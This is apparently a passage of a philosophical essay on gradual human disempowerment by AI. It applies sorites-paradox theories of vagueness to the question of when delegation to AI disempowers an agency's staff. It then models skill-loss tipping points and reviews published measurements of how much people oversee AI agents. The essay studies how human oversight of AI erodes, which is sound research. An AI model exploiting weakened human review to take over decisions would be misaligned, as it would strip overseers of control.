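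The tolerance premise here is that one more handover never disempowers the staff, so by the usual sorites reasoning they are not disempowered even at stage 1,000. The argument works equally well in reverse: the staff are disempowered at stage 1,000, and getting back one class of parking permits would not change that, so they were already disempowered at stage 0. Most philosophers agree that this reasoning is flawed, but they disagree about where the flaw is, and so about whether there was a first handover that disempowered the staff.

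### Definitions without a threshold

Published definitions of disempowerment don't identify the step at which it begins. Sienicki and Sienicki define permanent human disempowerment as the permanent loss of both meaningful influence over the long-term course of civilisation and realistic means of restoring it. "Meaningful", "long-term" and "realistic" are all vague. People who win one in ten of their appeals against an AI system's decisions have a realistic way to challenge it, and people who win one in a million don't, but there is no exact success rate at which the change occurs.

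Sienicki and Sienicki represent human agency by a number from 0 (none) to 1 (strong influence), and they warn that this is neither a calibrated scale nor a universal threshold. The number also does not specify how influence is spread among people or which decisions they can still contest. A society in which a thousand people direct the AI systems and everyone else has no say would therefore have no definite score. Sienicki and Sienicki reasonably decline to give a threshold, since any figure would be more exact than their concept of agency.

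"Permanent" is fairly precise, but it is hard to apply because it concerns the future, and people who have little influence today may regain it. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore ask for separate evidence that they can no longer do so.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, an earlier version of the paper that set out the standard thesis, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) call people disempowered when they can't "meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". In the economy, they distinguish relative disempowerment, where people stay wealthy but their share of economic influence shrinks, from absolute disempowerment, where people struggle to meet basic needs.

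"Disempowered" is ambiguous as well as vague. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* explains that a speaker can remove an ambiguity by saying which sense she means, but can't remove vagueness that way. Someone who specifies the relative sense, in which being disempowered means having too small a share of influence, still hasn't said how small is too small. Kulveit and colleagues call for research that estimates the degree of disempowerment, which suits a vague term better than searching for the date disempowerment began.

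### One exact step that nobody can identify

Epistemicism keeps ordinary logic, so it accepts that if the staff are not disempowered at stage 0 and are disempowered at stage 1,000, there is a first stage at which they are disempowered. Wright (1995) questions this view in *The Epistemic Conception of Vagueness*. He describes it as holding that the lines between red and not red or bald and not bald are completely sharp, and that vagueness is only our ignorance of where they lie.

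Timothy Williamson developed the best-known version in a 1994 book. In *Reply to Yli-Vakkuri*, he explains the ignorance by the way words get their meaning. Suppose the staff are first disempowered at stage 437. People could easily have used "disempowered" a little more strictly without noticing any difference, and the first stage would then have been, say, 440. Someone who says the staff are disempowered at stage 437 is therefore right only by luck, so they don't know it. If slight differences in use could have moved the boundary by up to 20 steps either way, people can know that the staff are not disempowered up to stage 416 and that they are from stage 457 onwards, but can only guess about the stages in between.

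Epistemicism is hard to believe because it implies that such loose talk draws an exact line. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the sorites criticizes the theory for multiplying mysteries, because its boundaries are unknowable and depend in an unknowable way on patterns of use that nobody can fully know. Williamson replies that no theory can calculate a word's meaning from its use, so it is unfair to demand this of epistemicism alone.

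Critics also point out that people are equally unwilling to assert or deny that a word applies to a borderline case, so their use of the word can't favour either answer. Williamson responds that a statement is false if nothing makes it true. But the result of applying this rule seems to depend on how the case is described. If nothing makes "the staff are disempowered" true at stage 437, then they are not disempowered. But nothing makes "the staff have effective influence" true at that stage either, so by the same rule they lack effective influence and are therefore disempowered. Williamson would need a reason to treat one of these descriptions as more basic than the other.

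Epistemicists have a better argument from betting. Someone who is certain of each handover that it didn't disempower the staff should be willing to bet against all 1,000. But she could win every bet only if the staff never became disempowered, so she should give each handover some small probability, 0.1% on average. The philosopher Hartry Field thinks this misdescribes how people think about vague words, since no rational man fears that he has just crossed the threshold into old age. It would be just as odd for an official to worry that the staff became disempowered when she signed handover 437.

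### A first step, but no particular one

Supervaluationists hold that disempowerment begins at some first stage, but that no particular stage can truly be called the first. *Vagueness, Truth and Logic* (Fine, 1975) is the classic statement of this view. It holds that people have left the meanings of vague words incomplete and could make them precise in many ways without misusing the words. Suppose that "disempowered" could reasonably begin to apply at any stage from 401 to 600, which gives 200 ways of making it precise. A statement is true if it is true on all of them, false if it is false on all of them, and otherwise neither.

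"The staff are disempowered at stage 500" is true on the 100 ways of making "disempowered" precise that put the beginning at stage 500 or earlier, and false on the other 100, so it is neither true nor false. "Some stage is the first" is true on all 200, but for each candidate stage, the claim that it is the first is true on only one. The general tolerance premise is false because it has an exception on all 200, at a different stage each time. Fine's method also keeps the connections between borderline cases. "If the staff are disempowered at stage 500, they are disempowered at stage 501" is true, even though neither half is true by itself.

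Supervaluationists say that some stage is the first at which people are disempowered, but that there is no particular stage of which this is true. Many people can't see how both claims could hold. Supervaluationists answer that there would be a sharp boundary only if it were true of a particular stage that it was the first. A contract can oblige a supplier to deliver one of ten identical printers without obliging it to deliver any particular one, and a word whose meaning isn't fully settled might work in a similar way.

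Graff (2000), who also published as Delia Graff Fara, objects in *Shifting Sands* that the theory doesn't explain why the tolerance premise is so tempting. Fine had suggested that people accept the premise partly because the location of the exception is arbitrary. Graff replies that such arbitrariness doesn't normally mislead anyone. If one person keeps tugging another's ear, which tug finally provokes anger is somewhat arbitrary, but nobody concludes that no tug will.

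### Truth in degrees

Degree theories explain the temptation more easily. They replace the choice between true and false with a scale from 0 (completely false) to 1 (completely true). Suppose the truth of "the staff are not disempowered" falls by 0.001 with each handover, from 1 at stage 0 to 0 at stage 1,000. Under a standard rule from the Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz, when Q is less true than P, "if P, then Q" falls short of 1 by the difference. Every tolerance premise is therefore 0.999 true.

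Each use of such a premise can take another 0.001 off the conclusion's degree of truth. The conclusion is 0.99 true after ten steps, half true after 500 and completely false after 1,000. An official who thinks "one more handover won't disempower us" is therefore almost right each time, but is mistaken to rely on that premise a thousand times in a row.

It is unclear where the numbers come from, or why stage 500 should get 0.5 instead of 0.47. Defenders can treat them as a model, just as a many-sided polygon is a good model of a circle even though a circle has no straight sides. The usual rules also make "the staff are disempowered and not disempowered" half true at stage 500, when it ought to be false. Edgington avoids this with degrees that behave like probabilities, so a contradiction always gets 0.

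A more serious problem for this subject is that influence has several dimensions. The staff of one agency may still make the final decisions about its budget, while the staff of another still make the final decisions about whom to prosecute. A single scale would have to rank the two groups, even though it may be impossible to say which is more disempowered.

### A boundary that moves with the comparison

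Contextualists think that the boundary shifts as people consider different cases. Graff observes that the standards for vague words vary with the occasion. A casting agent may tell an actor that he isn't bald enough to play Yul Brynner, and the next day call the same man bald when casting Mikhail Gorbachev. But when two things are conspicuously alike, people can't apply the word to one and withhold it from the other. Anyone who asks whether handover 437 disempowered the staff is attending to how alike stages 436 and 437 are, so she will put both on the same side of the boundary, which Graff writes "can never be where we are looking".

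Graff imagines an art collector who keeps red paintings in one room and orange ones in another, and receives a painted spectrum running from red to orange. If she cuts it in two without thinking, she may well choose an acceptable place, but if she deliberates she will find none, because the colours on either side of any cut are too similar. If Graff is right, an agency that reviews its delegations every few years could notice a change of category that an agency reviewing each handover would never find.

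Raffman (1994), in *Vagueness without paradox*, discusses 50 patches that run from red to orange. Neighbouring patches both look red when people judge them as a pair, but may look different when people judge them singly. Raffman and Hyde (2025), in *Notes to Sorites Paradox*, say that people will call someone aged exactly 65 "old" when they compare that age with 65 years and a day, and "middle-aged" when they compare it with a day under 65.

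Raffman and two psychologists also confirmed in experiments that people who have switched categories tend to keep the new one when they go back along the series. If officials do the same, they might first say "disempowered" at stage 520 on the way up, but keep saying it down to stage 480 on the way back. An inquiry that worked backwards from the end would then date the onset earlier than one that followed events in order. Applying the finding to "disempowered" is a guess, however. Hyde and Raffman caution in the 2018 version of *Notes to Sorites Paradox* that the experiments used colour words, and that words such as "old" or "rich" might not give the same results.

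The philosopher Jason Stanley objects that one can state the sorites argument using the vague word only once. For example, if the staff at stage 1 are not disempowered, then neither are those at stage 2, and if those aren't, then neither are those at stage 3, and so on. If the word occurs only once, it seems that its standard cannot shift. Raffman answers that "that elephant is big, and so is that flea" uses "big" once but applies two standards.

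Others object that contextualism explains why people accept the tolerance premise but doesn't show what is wrong with it, since an argument can be good or bad even if nobody ever thinks about it. Raffman's later theory answers this objection better. On this theory, a vague word has several equally permissible stopping places even when the context stays fixed. One competent speaker may start calling the staff disempowered at stage 480 and another at stage 520, and neither makes a mistake. Every permissible way of using the word stops somewhere, so the tolerance premise is false on all of them.

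MacFarlane treats vagueness as literal indecision about where to draw lines in *Vagueness as Indecision*. An agency can end its indecision by choosing a limit. But Zeller argues in *Against Metaphysics by Fiat* that an arbitrary stipulation can't settle whether the vague word already applied to the borderline case.

### Where the doubtful stages begin

In the supervaluationist example, the doubtful stages ran from 401 to 599, but those limits look too precise. If nobody can say which handover disempowered the staff, it seems that nobody can say which one first put the matter in doubt either. Philosophers call this higher-order vagueness, because "borderline case" has borderline cases of its own. For example, it is unclear when day becomes night, but also when twilight begins. A theory that puts a middle category between "disempowered" and "not disempowered" therefore replaces one implausibly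 sharp line with two. Degree theories still have a sharp line between complete truth and a truth of 0.999.

Supervaluationists can reply that it is vague which ways of making a word precise are reasonable. Williamson objects that being true on all reasonable ways of making the word precise would then lack properties that truth normally has. Higher-order vagueness is easier to explain on his own theory, since it can be treated as ignorance about how far our ignorance extends. In the earlier example, nobody would know that the margin was exactly 20 steps. Wright denies that there are any definite borderline cases.

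Fine later gave up supervaluationism, and in 2020 he argued that no case is borderline in isolation. On this view, someone who goes through all the stages in order must suspend judgement at some stage, but not at any particular one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares borderline status on this account to the bubble in a spirit level, which can move but never disappears.

The dispute affects a cautious agency, because a rule to stop before the doubtful stages begin is no more exact than a rule to stop before disempowerment begins.

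### Why clear cases stay clear

The ends of the series are clear cases on all of these theories. Graff points out that however much standards vary, no standard allows anyone to call the sun green, and every standard must count a clear afternoon sky as blue. Stage 1,000, where neither the staff nor the public can go back, is an equally clear case of disempowerment. For an epistemicist, it lies far outside the margin of ignorance. It counts as disempowerment on all 200 ways of making the word precise, and on the degree theory it is completely true that it is disempowerment.

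People can know that disempowerment has happened even if nobody can tell when it began, just as they can know that a man of 95 is old without knowing when he became old. A few philosophers, including Peter Unger in his early work, accepted that vague words such as "heap" or "bald" strictly apply to nothing. That view would not reassure the staff. If no one is ever disempowered because the word is vague, then no one ever has effective influence either, since that phrase is just as vague.

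### Who could take the blame

Theories of vagueness differ on who signed the decisive handover. If epistemicism is right, one official did, but she couldn't have known it, and the officials who signed the handovers just before and after hers acted on the same information. Blaming her alone would mean blaming her for bad luck. Supervaluationists would say that somebody signed the decisive handover, but that this is true of no particular official. On a degree theory, each signature only made "the staff are disempowered" slightly truer. If contextualism is right, an inquiry that compares each stage with the one before will clear every official.

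So none of the theories justifies singling out one official as the person who started disempowerment. Regardless of where "disempowered" begins to apply, an official may still deserve blame for approving a handover whose expected harm exceeded its gain, or for concealing evidence that the staff were losing influence.

Such charges can themselves be vague. Wen (2024), in *Towards a Realist Shifty Semantic Account of Moral Vagueness*, asks whether a driver may run a light that turned red a tenth of a second ago, or whether a parent may look away from a child for 30 seconds. Even if we knew the exact expected harm, it might still be unclear whether signing was permissible.

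Courts have to rule even on borderline cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that irrelevant influences such as the weather can then sway judges, and that a lottery weighted by how close each case comes to a clear crime could remove the bias. Asgeirsson sees more room for judgement. He admits that a judge can't tell better than anyone else whether a borderline case is drunk driving, but thinks that someone who knows what the legislature intended may be better at deciding whether it should count as drunk driving. A court could likewise ask whether the law should treat an agency's staff as having lost control, given what the law is meant to protect.

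### What research could find

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes relative borderline cases, which a better method could settle, from absolute ones, which no method could. Detectives sometimes couldn't tell which of two identical twins had committed a murder until they learned that identical twins have different fingerprints. Similarly, people may be unsure whether an agency's staff are disempowered only because nobody has checked whether the staff can still overturn an AI system's decision. But if people knew everything about which decisions the staff could still make or reverse, and still couldn't say whether to call them disempowered, more facts of that kind wouldn't help.

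It is easy to give up too soon on questions that seem unanswerable, though. A snake's tail, for example, begins where its rib cage ends. Many physicists stopped investigating whether heat is the absence of cold or cold the absence of heat after the physicist Ernst Mach ridiculed the question. Delegation may also have causal thresholds, such as a level beyond which it becomes self-reinforcing, and researchers could look for those without settling what "disempowered" means.

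Whether or not moral facts depend on how people use words, learning that 60% of people would call the staff disempowered at stage 500 would not tell an official whether to sign handover 501. Wen discusses a thought experiment by the philosopher Miriam Schoenfield in which a couple agonise over whether an abortion at 150 days would be permissible. An anthropologist gives them survey data on how their community uses the word "permissible", and after a night of analysis they conclude that it would be. The story is part of an argument that moral facts can't depend on usage in this way. Wen replies that the argument wrongly assumes that data about a word are enough to determine which acts it applies to.

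### Scoring a forecast of the date

Many forecasts of disempowerment can be scored even though the term is vague. Suppose the agency makes one handover a week, and the doubtful stages run roughly from 401 to 599. It enters them in the eighth year and leaves them in the middle of the twelfth. A forecast that the staff will be disempowered within five years is then false, and a forecast that this will happen within fifteen years is true. Only forecasts with deadlines during the doubtful stages are hard to score.

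A forecaster gives an 80% chance that the agency's staff will be disempowered within ten years, and after ten years the agency has reached about stage 520. A common scoring rule squares the gap between the forecast and the result, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no, so lower scores are better. The forecaster scores 0.04 if the staff count as disempowered and 0.64 if they don't. Epistemicists would say that one of these scores is correct but nobody can know which, while supervaluationists would say that neither is correct.

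A degree theorist could compare the forecast with the statement's degree of truth, 0.52, which gives a score of about 0.08. But anyone who said 52% would then get a perfect score, whether they knew exactly which stage the agency would reach or had no idea. The philosopher Stephen Schiffer thinks these two kinds of partial confidence follow different rules. On his view, if a man is borderline old and borderline bald, people should be as confident that he is both as they are of each claim separately, whereas ordinary probabilities usually fall when you add another claim.

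Forecasters can avoid the difficulty by predicting something more precise, such as how many classes of decision the staff will still control, or what share of a panel will call them disempowered. *Vagueness*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, models the word "tall" in a way that would also work for the panel's judgments. It lets the threshold for "tall" vary around 180 cm with a standard deviation of 5 cm, so a man of 185 cm has about an 84% chance of exceeding it.

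A forecast of permanent disempowerment, in Sienicki and Sienicki's sense, is harder to score even when the staff's present position is perfectly clear. A later recovery would prove it wrong, but no number of years without one would be enough to prove it right.

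## Whether feedback creates a tipping point

Forecasters would have better grounds for predicting permanent disempowerment if delegation had a tipping point, a level beyond which it would sustain itself and not reverse when the original push stopped. Such a point could exist even though "disempowered" is vague, just as water freezes at a definite temperature even though "cold" is vague. There may be a level of delegation beyond which people lose the skill and standing needed to take decisions back.

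A tipping point of this kind requires feedback, meaning that delegation leads to more delegation or makes past delegation harder to undo.

### Loops that could feed delegation

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that supervising AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks by themselves, makes people worse at supervising them. Someone who mostly approves an agent's proposals gets less practice at the work and so becomes worse at spotting a bad proposal. Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation: the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails.

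Mitchell and colleagues raise the possibility that training adds another feedback loop. Developers often train AI on users' approvals. If tired users approve anything that reads smoothly, training will reward confident summaries that are easy to skim, and users will check even less.

One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while a long plan is running. That is a good reason to expect adaptation to be harder. But skill might still fall for a while and then level off, in which case there would be no tipping point.

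*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes a feedback loop inside institutions. Once AI can recommend decisions almost instantly, human deliberation looks like a wasteful delay, so institutions cut it. The people they bypass lose the expertise and standing to contest AI's recommendations, which makes further delegation look sensible.

Sahoo's equations put the point of no return 15 to 20 years away, or 8 to 50 years away with other rates of loss. The rates are poorly supported. One source for them is a paper titled *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory*, which is an odd basis for a rate of skill loss. A bigger problem is that the equation for human capacity has no term that could raise it, so Sahoo assumes that the loss is irreversible. Sahoo also points out that US federal spending on prevention and long-term planning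 fell after 2007 and never recovered, but that is evidence about budgets, and something other than delegation to AI may explain it.

*When Autonomy Breaks* (Krook, 2025) describes a loop that could run even if AI always acted in people's best interests. People outsource decisions to save effort or get better results, lose the skill of deciding, and then have more reason to outsource. Krook expects a tipping point at which it "no longer makes sense" to rely on human decisions. But AI being the better choice would not by itself prevent people from going back to making their own decisions. Most households stopped baking bread because buying it made more sense, but they could start again.

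Krook compares this future to a conservatorship, in which a court puts a guardian in charge of an adult's decisions, and gives the example of the singer Britney Spears. Her conservatorship ended after 13 years because a court had the power to end it, but there might be no such court if all of humanity were in her position.

### A model of the agency's skill

A small model shows how a tipping point could arise. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not an estimate. Let S be the staff's skill at making the agency's decisions, from 0 (none) to 1 (full), and let d be the share of decisions that the agency has delegated, so that d is 0.5 at stage 500. Each year, skill changes by

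0.4S(1 − S) − 0.2d

The term 0.4S(1 − S) represents learning, which is slow when few skilled people are left to teach the others or when the staff have little left to learn. The term 0.2d represents the skill the staff lose because AI now makes decisions they used to practise on.

Learning is fastest at S = 0.5, where it adds 0.1 a year. The loss also reaches 0.1 a year when d is 0.5. If d is no higher than that, skill can settle at a level where learning makes up for the loss. If d is higher, the loss exceeds learning at every level of skill, so skill falls to zero. The table shows what happens if the agency starts with full skill, delegates a number of classes at once and then stops.

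| Classes delegated | Long-run result |
|---|---|
| 100 | Skill settles at 0.95 |
| 300 | Skill settles at 0.82 |
| 500 | Skill settles at 0.50 |
| 501 | Skill runs out after about 340 years |
| 550 | Skill runs out after about 40 years |
| 1,000 | Skill runs out after about 8 years |

Step 501 is decisive in this model, but even after fifty years no test of the staff could reliably detect its effect on their skill. After ten years, their skill would be 0.667 if the agency had stopped at 500 classes and 0.666 if it had stopped at 501. After fifty years, the figures would be 0.545 and 0.542. An official who compared the agency just before and just after the handover would find only that it had gained a unit of value. The harm comes much later, unlike the harm from a trigger that acts at once.

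However, step 501 is also easy to undo, because for about the first 170 years the agency could stop the decline by taking back a single class. The greater danger is that the agency passes 501 without noticing and keeps going, because at 550 classes it has decades instead of centuries to respond. Stopping at exactly 500 would not be safe either, because once skill had settled near 0.5, any accident that pushed it lower would start the same decline.

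### How much depends on the equation

The tipping point depends on the debatable assumption that staff lose the same amount of skill each year, however little they have left. If they instead lost a fixed share of their remaining skill, so that the loss was 0.2dS, skill would settle at 1 − d/2. Even an agency that delegated everything would then keep half its skill, and no single handover would be decisive.

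Battu (2026), in *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity*, finds a tipping point even though the loss is proportional. Battu assumes increasing returns to rebuilding skill, so an hour of practice achieves more in an office that still has mentors and good routines. With diminishing returns, recovery would be smooth. In Battu's numerical example, the high-skill state disappears once the intensity of AI assistance passes about 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1. With the same numbers, an institution past that tipping point could still restore its lost capacity by withdrawing AI completely, unless its capacity had already fallen below about 5% of the maximum.

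These models hold the amount of delegation fixed. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) models people who delegate more when AI does better than they do. Its model has only one stable level of skill when delegation is fixed, but two stable outcomes when delegation responds to results: full skill with no delegation, and no skill with full delegation. With the default numbers, a person who starts out as skilled as the AI ends up with no skill if they initially delegate slightly more than a third of tasks, and with full skill if they initially delegate slightly less than a third. Better AI makes losing all skill more likely, because people need more skill to outperform it.

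This is closer to the loops that Sahoo and Krook describe, and it doesn't require a constant yearly loss. If people learn from the AI's work while they delegate, they keep some skill even under full delegation.

Researchers have measured skill loss, but not a tipping point. Park, Kim and Han (2026) collect several findings in *The enrichment paradox*. Students who had used GPT-4 freely scored 17% lower than others on exams without it. Doctors who had used AI in colonoscopies for 12 weeks found precancerous growths 21% less often once they worked without it. Park and colleagues use such figures to set the rate of forgetting in a model where human skill collapses once AI reaches about 85% of expert ability. They acknowledge that the evidence supports the rates of forgetting but not the threshold. One measurement before AI use and one after can't show whether skill would have levelled off, collapsed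 or come back.

### Resistance and reversal

People may also push back. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises gradual scenarios, including those of Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al., for counting only feedback that makes things worse. In these scenarios, society slides towards catastrophe with hardly any opposition. Jedlička thinks this is unlikely, because people interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight over it. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers did the same in the 1830s. More recently, writers have gone on strike for rules on the use of AI. Psychologists also find that people who feel a freedom is under threat often try to win it back. The United States, China and the European Union also regulate AI differently, so they may delegate at different speeds.

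Jedlička admits that current protests are too small to stop the spread of AI, and that early choices can lock a society in. People whose jobs depend on AI might defend it as fiercely as others oppose it. Societies have often corrected course, but Jedlička warns that this record is subject to survivorship bias and doesn't guarantee another recovery when AI is more capable than people. The critique therefore gives much more reason to expect a wider range of futures than to expect good ones.

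Suppose the agency in the model resists the loss of skill by retraining its staff harder as their skill falls, which adds c(1 − S) to the yearly change in skill. With c = 0.1, the tipping point moves from stage 500 to about stage 781. If c is about 0.17 or higher, staff who start with full skill never lose all of it, even if the agency delegates everything. With c = 0.2 and full delegation, their skill settles at 0.5.

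So a fairly modest restoring force can remove the catastrophe from the model if it grows as skill declines. It works less well if retraining depends on the remaining skilled staff. For example, raising the learning rate from 0.4 to 0.5 then moves the tipping point only to stage 625.

Timing also matters, and opposition that builds up only after people see the damage may come too late. Suppose the agency has delegated 550 classes and protesters force it to take back 60. If they succeed after 20 years, when skill has fallen to 0.5, skill recovers to 0.57. If they succeed after 34 years, when skill has fallen to 0.3, it keeps falling, because the agency would by then have to take back more than 130 classes to reverse the decline.

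Institutions can also require practice before anyone protests. In simulations by Park and colleagues with AI at 90% of expert ability, making people do a fifth of their tasks without AI raised long-run skill from 0.16 to 0.31, which is still low. But *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) points out that keeping a worker involved who performs worse than the AI lowers output now, even as the worker learns. A public agency can decide to accept that loss, but a firm with tight margins may not be able to.

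### Where a real threshold might lie

The most important threshold is the loss of reversibility, since Sienicki and Sienicki do not count dependence or a temporary loss of control as permanent disempowerment. Sahoo places a "reversibility threshold" at the point where rebuilding human expertise would cost so much that no institution would choose to do it. This threshold could be real, but it would shift with how good AI had become and how much voters were willing to pay. A long AI outage, for example, might suddenly make rebuilding seem worth the cost.

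An agency can test whether it can still take decisions back from AI by returning one class of them to its staff for a few months. Battu proposes a stronger test, in which researchers bring similar teams to the same level of AI assistance by different routes. If teams that once relied on AI more heavily do worse on unfamiliar problems, then past reliance matters as well as current use. If those teams also fail to recover without special retraining, that would be evidence of a threshold. Nobody can run this experiment on a whole society, and a government's success in taking back decisions about parking permits would be weak evidence that it could take back control of its army.

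Staff may keep the right to overrule AI long after they have stopped using that right well. In *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026), 17% of 8,356 risk scenarios for AI agents at work involve people who stop questioning or checking what the agent produces. The scenarios are imagined, so they don't show how often this happens. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in an agent's output and counting how many the reviewers catch. That count is better evidence of how well reviewers check than the number of times they overrule the agent, which may fall because the agent has improved.

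The share of planted errors that reviewers catch would probably fall by degrees, say from 90% to 60% and then to 20%. A veto that weakens this way has no threshold unless a lower catch rate itself leads to less checking. Researchers could test for this feedback by giving reviewers different workloads and seeing whether small differences between the reviewers grow over time. A veto can also disappear at a definite point if AI starts to act faster than anyone could intervene, which engineers can measure directly.

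A tipping point is most plausible when new people don't learn the skill, because it usually takes skilled people to train them. The evidence is less worrying for people who already have the skill. According to *AI as Teammate* (2026), which is about medical training, their loss of skill shows up in performance assessments, and the remedy is in principle simply to resume practice. That remedy doesn't work for people who never learned. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns that AI is likely to take over the tasks on which beginners learn, and proposes giving junior staff work at the edge of their ability.

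People can also lose the judgement they would need to notice the problem. Some recruiters interviewed for *Resume-ing Control* (2026) had used AI to gain new skills, but others no longer thought carefully about which tasks to give it. Some junior recruiters felt unable to do parts of the job themselves.

Huang and Vishnoi suggest estimating people's skill from occasional tasks done without AI, and using the estimates to predict who will recover and who will become dependent. If people just on either side of the predicted boundary then ended up with very different skill levels, that would support a tipping point, whereas similar levels would count against one.

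An office that crossed a clear threshold could still recover its lost skills, as long as it could hire people from elsewhere or learn from good records. AI might even teach them. Recovery would be much harder if every office had stopped training people at about the same time.

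## The objection that delegation can be measured

A chart of how much an agency has delegated might reveal trouble long before its staff lose their skills. The self-torturer seems to have no such chart of his pain, so one could object to comparing him to the agency at all.

People know pain only by feeling it. If the self-torturer can't feel the difference between settings 436 and 437, he can consult only his own reports from other days. Delegation, however, leaves a trace, because when an agency lets AI decide a class of permits, somebody signs a contract, changes a software setting and stops initialling letters. An official who has noticed no change can still look up that AI now decides 437 of the agency's 1,000 classes, up from 250 a year ago.

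Someone who raises this objection can grant that small losses add up and that nobody senses any one of them, but deny that anyone has to rely on sensing them. An agency can count the decisions it has delegated, compare the total with that of the year it started delegating, publish the count every month and set an alarm to go off at 300. On her view, the puzzle about imperceptible harm doesn't apply to delegation, because the puzzle depends on the limits of sensation and an agency can track delegation in its records.

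### What AI companies have counted

AI companies already keep records of this kind. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with AI agents. The data included whole sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and a sample of about a million single actions, such as running a program or sending a message, by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models.

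The researchers timed Claude Code's turns. A turn starts when the agent begins work and ends when it finishes or asks a question, or when the user interrupts it. The median turn stayed near 45 seconds, so somebody watching typical turns would have seen no change. But the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

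The rise was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out, so Anthropic doubts that better models alone explain it. Users may also have come to trust the agent and given it more ambitious work. The longest turns became somewhat shorter again after mid-January, perhaps because the number of users doubled over the following weeks.

At the time, Claude Code asked for approval before each action by default, but users could switch this off. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, and those with 750 did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic infers that people shift from approving each action to stepping in when something goes wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* gives a less comforting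 description, that even experienced users let more than 90% of turns pass without intervening.

Experience may be only part of the cause, because the heaviest users may have been readier to delegate from the start. The approval figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when the study appeared in February had averaged about five or more a day.

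A later study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), examined who makes the decisions. An AI classifier read about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by 235,000 people from October 2025 to April 2026, listed the meaningful decisions in each session, and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change.

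Delegation has gone further inside the companies that build AI. By August 2026, agent hours at Anthropic outnumbered employee hours 6 to 1. OpenAI's researchers use coding agents throughout the day, often several at once, but the company's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that people still set the research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that about 88% of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on a new model, concluded that AI was automating some components of AI research but had not significantly accelerated the whole process.

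Anthropic wants figures like these to be published regularly. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three metrics: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee the actions of agents, and how a company divides its computing power among uses. Wheatley (2026) reported the reasons for each in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*. The research metric should help show whether AI is moving from collaborating with people to leading them, for example by choosing the direction of research. Agents need oversight because they now pass work to other agents. Computing power is one of the easiest inputs for outsiders to verify.

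### The self-torturer's dial has numbers too

The self-torturer also has good records. His dial is numbered, so he always knows how many times he has advanced and how much he has earned. These records don't help him much, because the dial measures current, and he needs to know how much worse each increase makes his life.

Records of delegation would give the agency the numbered dial it has so far lacked, but the number alone would not show whether the agency was better off overall. Suppose the records place it at stage 312, with 312 units gained. If each handover has lost it influence worth 0.1 units, the agency is about 281 units better off than when it started. If each has lost it influence worth 3 units, it is 624 units worse off.

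The objector can reply that numbers are still useful. The self-torturer can try setting 600, find it unbearable and resolve to stay well below it, which he couldn't do with a blank dial. But the number helps him only because he also knows how setting 600 feels. The agency likewise needs to measure how much control it has, as well as count its handovers.

The agency has an advantage here because control isn't a sensation, so outsiders can test whether the staff still have it. The objector is right that a loss may be measurable even if nobody notices it, but she is wrong to treat the number of handovers as a measure of that loss.

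### Tasks, authority and the ability to take them back

A single count of delegation can conflate the tasks AI does, its authority to decide, and people's ability to take either back. If AI drafts every letter in a permit office but an official reads each file and decides, the office has delegated much of its work but none of its authority. In another office, officials write and sign everything themselves, but AI has considerable authority despite doing little of the work, because it picks which applications they see.

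A third office might let AI both do the work and make the decisions, but keep trained staff and good records, so that it could run everything by hand again within a week. This office has delegated more than the other two, yet it may be the least at risk of disempowerment.

Most of the published figures track tasks or authority, and few track the ability to take them back.

| Figure | What it mostly tracks | Why it can mislead |
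|---|---|---|
| Longest turns, up from under 25 to over 45 minutes | Tasks | A faster model does the same work in a shorter turn |
| 6 agent hours for each employee hour | Tasks | Running the same test twice doubles the agent hours |
| Full auto-approval, 20% of sessions for new users and over 40% for experienced ones | Authority | Some users watch closely instead of approving |
| People make 70% of planning and 20% of execution decisions | Authority | Choosing a goal may count no more than choosing a format |
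| 88% of code changes need a human to steer or contribute | Tasks and authority together | Setting the direction and fixing one line both count |
| 0.8% of agents' actions appear irreversible | Ability to take back single actions | Actions that people can undo singly may be hard to undo together |

The figures on tasks are poor evidence of lost control, and people who delegate more may even have more control. Anthropic rated how well users understood the task at hand. A typical instruction from a novice led Claude to take about five actions, while one from an expert led to twelve and produced five times as much text. Yet the experts were better at steering Claude. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 15% of the experts' ended in a success that the researchers could verify, compared with 4% of the novices'.

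Authority is closer to what people fear losing, and the evidence about it is mildly reassuring. Users mostly decide what to build, and OpenAI's managers and researchers decide what to deploy. But the classifier counted decisions within sessions, and the study left out the many non-interactive runs, where people presumably decide least.

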